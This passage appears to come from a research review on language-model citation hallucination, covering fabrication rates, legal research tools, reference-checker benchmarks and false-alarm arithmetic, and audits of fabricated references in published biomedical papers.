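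| Non-disclosure | 34.9 / 16.5 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 7.8 / 41.0 |
| Combined | 10.6 / 35.9 | 0.5 / 45.2 | 0.8 / 38.6 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

Of the three individual conditions, the restriction to recent years did the most damage. The models almost always obeyed it, with at most 2.6% of any model's citations falling outside the period, but the program could confirm hardly any of their references. A user who asks for up-to-date sources from a model that cannot search will therefore tend to get references with plausible dates to papers that don't exist.

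The survey prompt raised Claude Sonnet's share of real references above baseline but lowered Qwen's. Claude Sonnet may have improved because a broad question let it draw on well-known papers. The non-disclosure rule had little effect on fabrication, but the models gave fewer DOIs under it, so more citations were hard to check.

The fabrication figures are probably too low. The researchers checked 100 citations by hand, including 35 that the program had left unresolved. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unresolved. If the same proportions held for all of Claude Sonnet's unresolved baseline citations, its fabrication rate would rise from 16% to about 37%. This estimate is based on only 35 citations, and the models are old as of late 2026. The ranking of the prompts is more reliable than the rates, because it stayed the same when the researchers applied this correction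 to every model.

### Court decisions and statutes from memory

Liu and colleagues compared how eight generations of ChatGPT cite court decisions. Each was the default model in the free version at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They gave every model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modelled on real filings in which courts had found invented citations. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and Westlaw.

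A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its volume and page. This definition can include a real case with a wrong volume or page number, which is not a fabricated source. It leaves out all real cases cited for claims they do not support.

The rate of false citations fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Liu and colleagues point out that newer models also put more citations into each document, so the number of false ones can grow even when the rate does not.

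Newer models also cite more obscure cases. Other courts had cited GPT-3.5's typical case more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o's. But obscurity alone cannot explain the later increase, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases but had the lowest rate. The series covers only the free default models and ends with GPT-5.1, so it leaves out stronger paid models and those released in 2026.

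Models cite statutes more reliably than court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned in their essays. The annotator marked 66.9% of the precedents as hallucinated but only 14.8% of the laws. These figures include real sources that a model misquoted. One possible reason is that the articles in a law are numbered in order, so even a wrong guess will often match a real article.

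Models can still know little about statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, recalled any Thai law. With search, 27 models scored higher and six scored lower, but even the best model scored only 7.78 out of 10 on its legal answers.

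### Sources found by searching

A model with access to a search engine may not use it for every reference. Xu and colleagues ran part of their test with online search turned on and found no consistent effect on fabrication across the 13 models. They also told the models to reason step by step in those runs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of search.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examines chatbots that do search, using records of real conversations and laboratory tests. Most of the web addresses they cited came from their search results. In the real conversations, the chatbots cited between 1.7% and 34% of the results they received, depending on the platform, and favoured better-known sites. They also cited some addresses from memory, and search-connected models can fabricate these. The study found hallucinations among both kinds of citation,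 so a page found by search can still be a bad source for the answer.

A system can rule out invented papers if it takes every reference from a scholarly index. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCite*, built one that works in four steps:

1. One model marks the places in a draft that need a citation.
2. A second model infers what each citation is for and writes search terms.
3. A third model sends the terms to Semantic Scholar and compares the papers that come back with the claim.
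4. If none of them fits, it rewrites the search terms and tries again.

The researchers tested ReCite on 200 paragraphs from computer science papers after removing the citations to 1,023 papers. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of the system's choices that were right with the share of right answers it found. The best version scored 89.7% for putting citations in the right places but only 39.2% for also choosing the papers the human authors had cited. The best score among larger general-purpose models following similar steps was 33.1%.

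The strict comparison probably understates ReCite's performance, because several papers can often support the same sentence. It scored 55.1% on a more lenient measure. Every paper it cited was real, so an existence check would have passed them all, even though many were not the ones the authors had chosen.

### The 2024 test of legal research tools

Several companies have advertised legal tools with vetted collections as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran the first preregistered test of this claim, which means that they registered their questions and methods before they began. They tested three products:

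- **Lexis+ AI**, which searches LexisNexis's cases, statutes, regulations and legal treatises.
- **Westlaw AI-Assisted Research**, which searches Thomson Reuters's database of cases, statutes and regulations.
- **Ask Practical Law AI**, also from Thomson Reuters, which searches about 90,000 practical guides and other resources by the company's lawyers.

For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without a search tool.

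The 202 questions included 80 on general legal research, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that varied between places or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach a solar panel.

The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. A grader who had not seen the original marks regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

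An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported something. For example, an answer that correctly says the Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is a hallucination, because the case, though real, is about something else. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused or gave no source, and accurate if it was correct and properly supported.

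| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for at least one error. Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to most questions, which Magesh and colleagues attribute to its smaller collection. An allowlist with low coverage leaves such gaps, although here the user could at least see that an answer was missing.

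The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates do not measure how often the tools fail in ordinary use. They are enough to test the advertised claim that the tools had eliminated hallucinations, since that claim should hold for hard questions too.

### How many of those errors were invented cases?

An allowlist ensures only that a cited source exists, while the 17% to 33% range covers much more than non-existent sources. Magesh and colleagues do not give a separate rate for non-existent cases. None of the twenty hallucinations they print from the three tools involves an invented case. One describes a paragraph that does not appear in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, and the other nineteen misstate or misapply real law.

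Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from *Arturo D.* as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it as support. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge.

The causes also differed between the tools. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and sources that did not apply to the question contributed to 38%. In Westlaw's tool, the most common cause was faulty reasoning about the documents it had found, which contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. Making the allowlist longer or stricter would not correct that kind of error.

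Excluding bad sources can hide an error. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw marks as no longer good law. If so, the filter left the outdated rule in the text without a source for the reader to check.

Later writers have sometimes overlooked how broad the definition is. Naboulsi treats the 17% to 33% range as evidence that fabrication persists in tools built to prevent it, but most of the errors counted could involve real cases that were misused. The rate of invented cases was probably much lower, though it may not have been zero. Magesh and colleagues mention a separate 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases dated 2025.

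LexisNexis drew the same distinction when it released a second version of the product, promising only that every linked citation would be free of hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues accept that the tool links to real documents, but object that a tool could meet this standard by answering every question with *Brown v. Board of Education*. Both positions are consistent with the data, because LexisNexis's claim is about whether the cited documents exist, while the researchers also checked whether those documents support the answers.

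LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), which collects the objections to the study, reports that Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower rate and offered to help develop benchmarks. The company had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times before they first released their results. A commentator quoted by LLRX notes that neither company has published the data behind its objections.

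A stronger objection is that the 2024 figures don't measure how the newer products perform. LexisNexis released its newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and in August 2025 Thomson Reuters released the CoCounsel version that LLRX discusses. But CoCounsel has not ended the misuse of real cases. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer used it for a brief that contained false quotations from real authorities.

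Independent evidence on newer products is scarce. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) surveys the published tests of legal AI and finds that they appear slowly, measure different tasks and each cover particular tools at one point in time. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) still gives the 17% to 33% range for commercial legal research tools.

Court records offer some indirect evidence. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports over four hundred court cases worldwide with AI-fabricated citations or statutes, and says that most of the incidents came from consumer chatbots rather than commercial legal platforms. Vetted collections would produce this pattern if they prevent invented cases, but it could also reflect how many people use each kind of tool and how carefully they use it.

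### An approved source in the wrong version

A vetted collection can also supply an outdated version of the right law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law as of September 2026. In 50.7% of them, the court cited at least one provision that Thailand has since amended or repealed.

In a 2014 case, a woman claimed her late sister's pension payment. The court refused because the law at the time did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model produced the court's answer from the old text and the opposite answer from the current text.

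The researchers gave 13 models either the old or the current version of the correct section. Using the current version instead of the old one lowered scores on a ten-point scale by 0.25 points for amended law and 0.79 points for repealed law, where the current statute contained nothing to cite. Changes in wording alone made no difference.

An allowlist that identifies a law only by its section number would accept both the old and current versions. A checker would also confuse the two if it compared a claim about an old case with today's statute. Both methods therefore need to include the date in the identifier of any source that can change.

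### Constrained and post-hoc citation compared

Another experiment starts with documents that are already known to be relevant and tests how well models cite them. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked two small open models to follow each claim with a document's identifier and an exact quotation. They compared three methods:

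- **Prompting:** the instructions describe the format, and the model may or may not follow it.
- **Constrained decoding:** software permits only output that fits the format and, inside a quotation, only words from the supplied document.
- **Post-hoc alignment:** the model writes its answer freely, and software then replaces each inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the document.

"Post-hoc" here means attaching evidence to finished text. It is not a form of open verification, because the documents are real from the start and no step tests whether a source exists.

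The questions came from three collections. ASQA contains general questions with one or two documents each, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with five each, and ExpertQA contains questions from 32 professional and academic fields with about three each. The table gives F1 scores for citing the right documents, first for Qwen3-8B and then for Gemma-3-12B.

| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
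| Prompting | 33.9 / 18.2 | 58.1 / 36.6 | 56.4 / 42.2 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 / 39.4 | 43.4 / 38.9 | 65.8 / 56.1 |
| Post-hoc alignment | 81.0 / 53.2 | 49.3 / 43.4 | 53.9 / 44.2 |

Neither method of enforcing the format was better in every case. Both greatly improved scores on ASQA, but on BioASQ they lowered Qwen's score and raised Gemma's only slightly. The models were usually worse at finding the right passage than at finding the right document. On BioASQ, Qwen's F1 score for passages was 6.2 with prompting, 17.4 with constrained decoding and 24.2 with post-hoc alignment.

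Yeginbergen and colleagues conclude that the models are generally good at identifying relevant documents. The BioASQ scores suggest a less favourable reading. F1 is calculated as follows:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose all five documents are relevant and a model cites two of them. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 40%, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 57%. That is about what Qwen scored with prompting, the best result on BioASQ. A model can therefore score this well while ignoring more than half of the evidence.

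Throughout the experiment, most answers cited only a few of the relevant documents, even with constrained decoding. On BioASQ, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents, compared with 40% if citations had been spread evenly. The order in which a search tool lists its results could therefore determine which approved sources a reader sees.

Strict enforcement also left some questions unanswered. If a model failed to produce a valid quotation after three more attempts, the system returned a message that it could not answer from the documents. This happened about 40% of the time on ASQA, probably because some of the documents contained no sentence that directly supported an answer. A refusal is better than a false quotation in such cases, but it also withholds answers that the model might have given correctly without a quotation.

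Larger models may well cite more of what they receive, since Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B are far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants.

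## Tests of reference checkers against known answers

Many reference checkers catch most of the faulty references in a test, but they also flag between 4% and 75% of the sound ones. When fabricated references are rare, as in ordinary papers, even a 4% false-alarm rate makes most flags wrong. Programs that read court opinions are good at catching invented cases and false quotations but often miss a citation to the wrong page.

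A test can measure false alarms only if it includes both sound and faulty references and someone has established beforehand which are which. Sorting them takes a lot of manual work, so the tests on real documents are small, and the larger ones mostly use errors that researchers planted.

### Five checkers on 104 references

For *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, two researchers at GESIS, a German social science institute, manually checked every reference in three scholarly documents. They found 71 sound references and 33 problematic ones, then ran five checkers on them.

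| Tool | Where it searches | Problematic references flagged (recall) | Sound references flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Five databases, then the web with a language model's help | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | At least nine databases and services | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
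| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | Local copies of three bibliographies | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. HalRef flagged sound and problematic references at nearly the same rate, so on this sample its flags were no evidence of a problem.

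The researchers trace the errors to garbled PDF text, missing or incomplete database records, and limits on how many automated requests a database accepts. Several tools also depend on extra software that the user must set up correctly.

Searching more databases helps only with missing records. Hallucinator searched the most databases and still flagged 39% of the sound references. HalRef is built for PDF files laid out like computational linguistics conference papers, which may partly explain its poor result.

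The sample is small and uneven. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so its layout and subject could account for much of the result. The "problematic" category also includes more than fabricated references, such as real works with a wrong title, author, venue or DOI, and works whose publication status the writer gave inconsistently. HalluCiteChecker looks for titles that match no known paper, so some of the 15 references it missed may have been real papers with other details wrong.

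### The same checker on an ordinary reference list

Almost a third of the references in that test were problematic. Fabricated references are far rarer in published work. The GESIS researchers quote an audit that estimated their share in 2025 at 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and 0.39% on arXiv. At a base rate of 0.3%, the precision formula gives the following for RefChecker:

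precision = (0.003 × 0.970) ÷ (0.003 × 0.970 + 0.997 × 0.507) = 0.0057, or about 0.6%

In a batch of 10,000 references, 30 would be fabricated and RefChecker would flag 29 of them. It would also flag about 5,055 of the 9,970 that were not fabricated. A person checking the flagged references would find one fabricated reference in every 175.

HalluCiteChecker's precision would also be 0.6%, because its lower recall offsets the benefit of fewer false alarms. Hallucinator would have the highest precision of the five tools, at 0.7%.

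The small sample does not change this conclusion. With 71 sound references, the 95% confidence interval for RefChecker's false-alarm rate runs from about 39% to 62%, and even at 39% its precision would be below 1%. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 0.3% of sound references. Higher precision is possible even when fabrication is rare. The pipeline behind an audit of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* filtered its flags in several stages and reached 91% precision.

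The calculation treats every reference as either fabricated or entirely correct. Real reference lists also contain many genuine works with a wrong year or a misspelled author name, and RefChecker would flag many of those too. These flags would help an author correct a bibliography, but would give an editor looking for invented sources even more to work through.

### A larger test with fourteen kinds of error

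For *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a collection of 2,526 references. The correct ones come mostly from five well-known machine learning conferences. The researchers made faulty ones by altering real references, asking language models to invent new ones, and writing some by hand to evade checkers. They also included 108 fabricated references found in real documents.

Each faulty reference is labeled with one of 14 kinds of error. Some errors, such as a DOI that does not exist, take a single lookup to find. Harder ones include a real DOI attached to the wrong details and a title that differs from a real paper's by one or two words.

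The table shows results for some of the checkers on 1,119 of these references. "From memory" means a language model judged the reference without looking anything up. The last column applies the precision formula to the measured rates at a base rate of 0.3%.

| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a 0.3% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
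| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 0.4% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 7.5% |

Looking up only DOIs misses almost four in five faulty references. Many errors leave the DOI working, and more than half of the sound references in the collection have no DOI to look up.

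Database access made GPT-5.1 more thorough but not more precise. The model could search up to five times for each reference, but it tended to flag the reference as soon as one search found no match.

The last row of the table shows a way around this problem, in which bibtex-updater, a rule-based program, settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit for such combinations. Even with that result, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong at a base rate of 0.3%.

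Most of the models also raised more false alarms about papers that appeared after their training data ended, so an author who cites the latest research would have more references to defend. When Kim and colleagues gave the models their cutoff date, the models flagged fewer recent papers, but mostly because they gave no verdict on them.

Which checker is best depends on what counts as a hallucinated reference. When Kim and colleagues rescored inaccurate citations of real works, a different checker came first. Conferences have not agreed on a definition, and a checker that is good at finding invented papers may be poor at finding wrong venues.

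### Asking a model whether a reference is real

An older test gave much worse results for language models. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models 100 references from their audit of published papers, one at a time, and asked whether each was valid. Half were. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Only ERNIE did better than chance, classifying 56% of the references correctly. It rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest score, at 27%, accepting 12 of the valid references and rejecting 15 of the invalid ones.

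Xu and colleagues turned on online search and step-by-step reasoning for this test, so the result shows that models can misjudge references even when given a search tool. It does not measure how well they judge from memory alone.

A score this far below 50% is odd, since a model with no relevant information should do about as well as guessing. The choice of references may have contributed. The invalid ones had got past peer reviewers, so they may have looked unusually convincing, while some of the valid ones may have been obscure.

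In the test by Kim and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the faulty references from memory, with a false-alarm rate of 16.1%. The model is newer, but the task was probably also easier, because papers from leading machine learning conferences are likely to be common in its training data. Neither result is strong evidence of how well a model would judge references to a regional history journal.

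### Authors give more away than titles

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, looked at which details expose a fabricated reference. They ran a free web tool, the AtomGPT reference checker, on 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. The tool searches Semantic Scholar for similar papers and scores the closest match from 0 to 100:

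score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

The checker labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79, and "likely hallucinated" below 60. Of the 100 fabricated references, it labeled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. Recall is 94% if a "partial" label counts as a warning and 66% if not.

The titles were often close to those of real papers, with an average similarity of 62 out of 100, but the authors' names rarely matched, with an average similarity of only 8. A checker that compared only titles would have accepted many of these references.

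The tool nevertheless gives the title more than twice the weight of the authors. When it cannot extract a detail, it also uses the title's score for that detail. For one of the six missed references, the title matched perfectly, a third of the authors matched, and the tool found no journal name. The score was 0.60 × 100 + 0.25 × 33.3 + 0.15 × 100 = 83.3, enough for "verified". In two other cases the tool extracted no authors, so a convincing title was enough. Neralla and colleagues suggest giving authors more weight, or refusing to verify a reference when the authors' names are missing.

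The test included no sound references, so it could not measure false alarms. The researchers note that a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### Errors planted in court briefs

For court filings, Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite. They started with 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. They took 1,000 excerpts from these briefs and planted errors in half. They added 300 short language-model summaries of what a case decided, and checked every one against Westlaw. The full set contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error.

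The test covers the five kinds of error that the group had identified in real filings:

- **Non-existent case:** a program replaced the citation with random numbers and the name of a reporter series that does not exist, such as "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183".
- **Mismatched name:** a program swapped the name or the number with that of another real case, and did so everywhere the case appeared in the brief.
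- **Wrong page:** a program changed the page number to an earlier page of the same opinion.
- **False quotation:** a language model replaced one or two words with synonyms.
- **Unsupported claim:** a language model changed the legal rule for which the brief cited the case. The faulty model-written summaries also belong here.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 tools to look up citations in CourtListener, search the web, open an opinion and search its text. After every action, it updated a written record listing citations as correct, hallucinated or undecided. It had up to 30 steps for each excerpt and used about 15 on average.

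Liu and colleagues published their first results in May 2026. A later version of the paper gives updated figures and also reports results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 4.8 model. The table shows the share of errors each system found.

| Error | GPT-5, first results | GPT-5, updated | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
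| Mismatched name | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| False quotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Unsupported claim | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |

GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent cases probably overstates its ability, because a made-up reporter series is easy to recognise. A chatbot that invents a case will usually place it in a real series, where a lookup may find nothing or a different case at that number.

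The tools made a large difference. Without them, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors. But in the updated results only 40.8% of its flags were correct, even though about a quarter of the citations in the full set contained an error. Claude Code found fewer errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. A clerk with many briefs to screen might prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer checking a single brief before filing might prefer GPT-5.

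Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the database. In the test set, CourtListener's lookup found no match for 132 correct citations, many because they had only a Westlaw or Lexis number. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same tools as GPT-5, flagged 65.9% of the 132 as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code about 11%.

The better systems kept searching when a database had no entry for a citation. CourtListener had none for "2006 WL 644442", the Westlaw number of *Walters v. Benedict College*, so GPT-5 searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number, and correctly accepted the citation. Claude Code often searched for the opinion itself instead, which can confirm that a case exists but not that its Westlaw number is right.

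GPT-5 also flagged mistakes that nobody had planted. One brief cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for a passage on page 68, and others misspelled the names of parties. The researchers added these errors to their answer key. Without this correction, the test would have counted the flags as false alarms.

### Why the wrong page is hard to catch

Liu and colleagues attributed GPT-5's first score on wrong pages, 18.2%, to lack of access rather than ability. American court opinions are in the public domain, but their official page numbers come from the formatting of commercial publishers. For many cases, only Westlaw and LexisNexis show where each page begins. In the later test, 19.9% of the opinions that the AI systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

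In one search, GPT-5 checked a brief that quoted two phrases from pages 608 and 609 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. It found both phrases in CourtListener's copy of the opinion, but that copy had no page markers. A document on a court website gave page numbers for parts of the decision. This was not enough to confirm the pages, so GPT-5 left them undecided and did not flag the citation. That was sensible, but a checker that does this will also miss page numbers that are wrong.

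GPT-5's score rose from 18.2% to 52.8% between the two sets of results, although the free databases it relied on presumably still lacked most page numbers, so access does not fully explain the scores.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) provides more direct evidence and removes the access problem. Verma gave 13 language models a passage from a court opinion or brief, along with the text of the cited page, and asked whether the citation supported the claim. He tested one of the models both with and without extended reasoning. In some examples he had replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and in others he had changed only the page.

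The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They usually missed a wrong page because it discussed the same topic, which they treated as sufficient support. For example, a page on remedies can share most of its vocabulary with a page on the duty to give notice, since both come from the same case.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest false-alarm rate on court opinions, 4.1%, but also the lowest recall on wrong pages, 36.5%. GPT-4o had the highest recall, 60.6%, but flagged 34.9% of the sound citations. Explicit instructions to check the cited page raised recall on wrong pages in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, and false alarms rose as well.

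Some of the apparent misses are probably not errors, because a changed page sometimes still supports the claim. Verma had three legal analysts label a small sample without seeing the answer key, and they agreed with it 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Even an excellent checker would therefore not reach 100%, but this disagreement is too small to account for models that miss around half of the wrong pages. Free access to page numbers would therefore help but not solve the problem.

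Models do much better when they can use the whole opinion and the exact page does not matter. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. A language model had written most of the claims, some accurate and others subtly wrong, for example with "admissible if" changed to "admissible regardless of". The models received the full decision and had to say whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

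The best models were right up to 97% of the time. Their errors included accepting claims that the decision did not support. Models were worse at noticing missing support than at noticing contradictions. They did worst when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision never cited, so a model can accept an invented authority even when it has the correct decision to check against.

### Web addresses that models check themselves

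Chatbots with web search often cite a page by its address, and the simplest way to check that the page exists is to open it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* distinguishes two reasons an address can fail to open. The researchers looked up each broken address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they called the address stale, because the page had existed and later disappeared. If the archive had no copy, they called the address hallucinated.

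One study examined the output of ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which could search the web. Between 5% and 18% of the web addresses they cited were broken, and between 3% and 13% were hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which writes long reports after many searches, had the highest rate and cited 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's deep research mode had a hallucination rate of 3.5%, and most of its broken links were stale.

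Four other OpenAI models produced no stale links. Every broken link they gave pointed to a page that the archive had never recorded. The researchers suggest that these models did not get the broken links from search results, since an outdated search index would have produced at least some stale ones.

The Wayback Machine is itself an incomplete database, so a real page that disappeared before the archive saved it counts as hallucinated. The researchers still consider their rates lower bounds, mainly because they did not count addresses where a website blocked their program. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the researchers did not measure the first.

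The same researchers then tested whether models could correct their own links. They gave three models 435 questions and a small program called urlhealth, which opens an address and checks the archive if the page is missing. The models could use it to check their links, replace the bad ones and check again.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links in final answers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
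| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

This result is better than any of the reference checkers achieved, partly because the task is easier. A web server usually returns a definite response, so checking a link doesn't require parsing a title or choosing a similarity threshold. The model can also replace a bad link immediately, whereas an editor who receives a flagged manuscript has to ask the author.

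The figures leave out addresses that the program could not judge. These made up 10% to 20% of the addresses the models proposed, mostly because a site blocked automated visitors, limited their requests or failed to respond. The researchers opened a separate sample of 600 such addresses in an ordinary web browser. Of these, 32% led to a working page, 57% led to a paywall or other barrier on a functioning site, and 11% were dead.

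If the same share of the undecided addresses was dead in the self-correction test, about another 2% of GPT-5.1's links would have been broken, more than three times the 0.6% that the program confirmed. Even this may be too low, because the researchers count a blocked page as not dead. A barrier on a publisher's site shows only that the site is running, and an invented address there might produce the same barrier.

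Self-correction also depends on how the model responds to a warning. In an early trial with GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still broken. The model called the program as instructed but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. It left 48 hallucinated addresses in place after as many as 14 rounds of checking.

The experiment did not test whether a page supported the claim it was cited for. A model could pass the urlhealth check by replacing a broken link with any page that loads, including one on a different subject.

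## Audits of published papers

Audits consistently find that fabricated references in published papers have become much more common since about 2024, but their estimates of how common differ. Two estimates from May 2026 for the same archive of biomedical papers differ by a factor of about twenty. To deal with false alarms, one research team judged references individually and excluded every doubtful case, while the other estimated only the total.

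### Judging each reference

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the first estimate as a letter to *The Lancet*. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* includes much of the letter. The team scanned 2,471,758 papers that entered the open-access part of PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These papers contain 125.6 million references, and the team checked only the 97.1 million that have a PubMed number.

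1. A program retrieved the record for each number from PubMed and Crossref and compared it with the details in the citing paper.
2. Automated rules removed mismatches that came from garbled text.
3. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, removed mismatches that looked like careless citing. For example, one paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", a loose shortening of a real article's much longer title.
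4. The program searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classified a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025, and among papers from early 2026 (up to 18 February) it was one in 277.

Topaz called false alarms the project's hardest technical problem in an interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. With 97 million references, a checker that wrongly flagged one sound reference in a thousand would produce 97,000 false alarms. Three independent reviewers examined 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%. If that holds for all 4,046 flags, about 364 are wrong, a false-alarm rate of roughly four in a million. The five checkers in the GESIS test wrongly flagged 28% to 75% of sound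 references.

The 91% is an average over a period in which fabrication grew more than tenfold, so the early flags are probably less reliable than the late ones. The program flagged about four references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026, a 14-fold increase. If about 1.5 flags per 10,000 papers were mistakes throughout, correct flags rose from about 2.5 to 55.4, a 22-fold increase.

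The validation did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many fabricated references the program missed. The largest gap probably comes from checking only references with a PubMed number. A paper that nobody wrote has no PubMed number, so the audit includes a reference to it only if a person or program attached a different article's number. One reader, commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), suspects that publishers' software often does this through inexact matching. The same reader found a materials science paper, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine apparently invented references. Some listed "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors, and the nine DOIs did not resolve.

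### What happened to the flagged papers

When Topaz's team finished in February 2026, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references. Many of these papers were only months old, so some corrections may have been pending. The team didn't test whether publishers knew about the problem.

According to CIDRAP, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. In the worst case the letter describes, a surgical paper in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. Topaz told Retraction Watch that such a paper deserves retraction, but that a correction may be enough where one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. Two former editors of *JAMA* journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference.

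Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz attributes the difference partly to reviews' longer reference lists. The rate per reference may therefore differ much less, or not at all.

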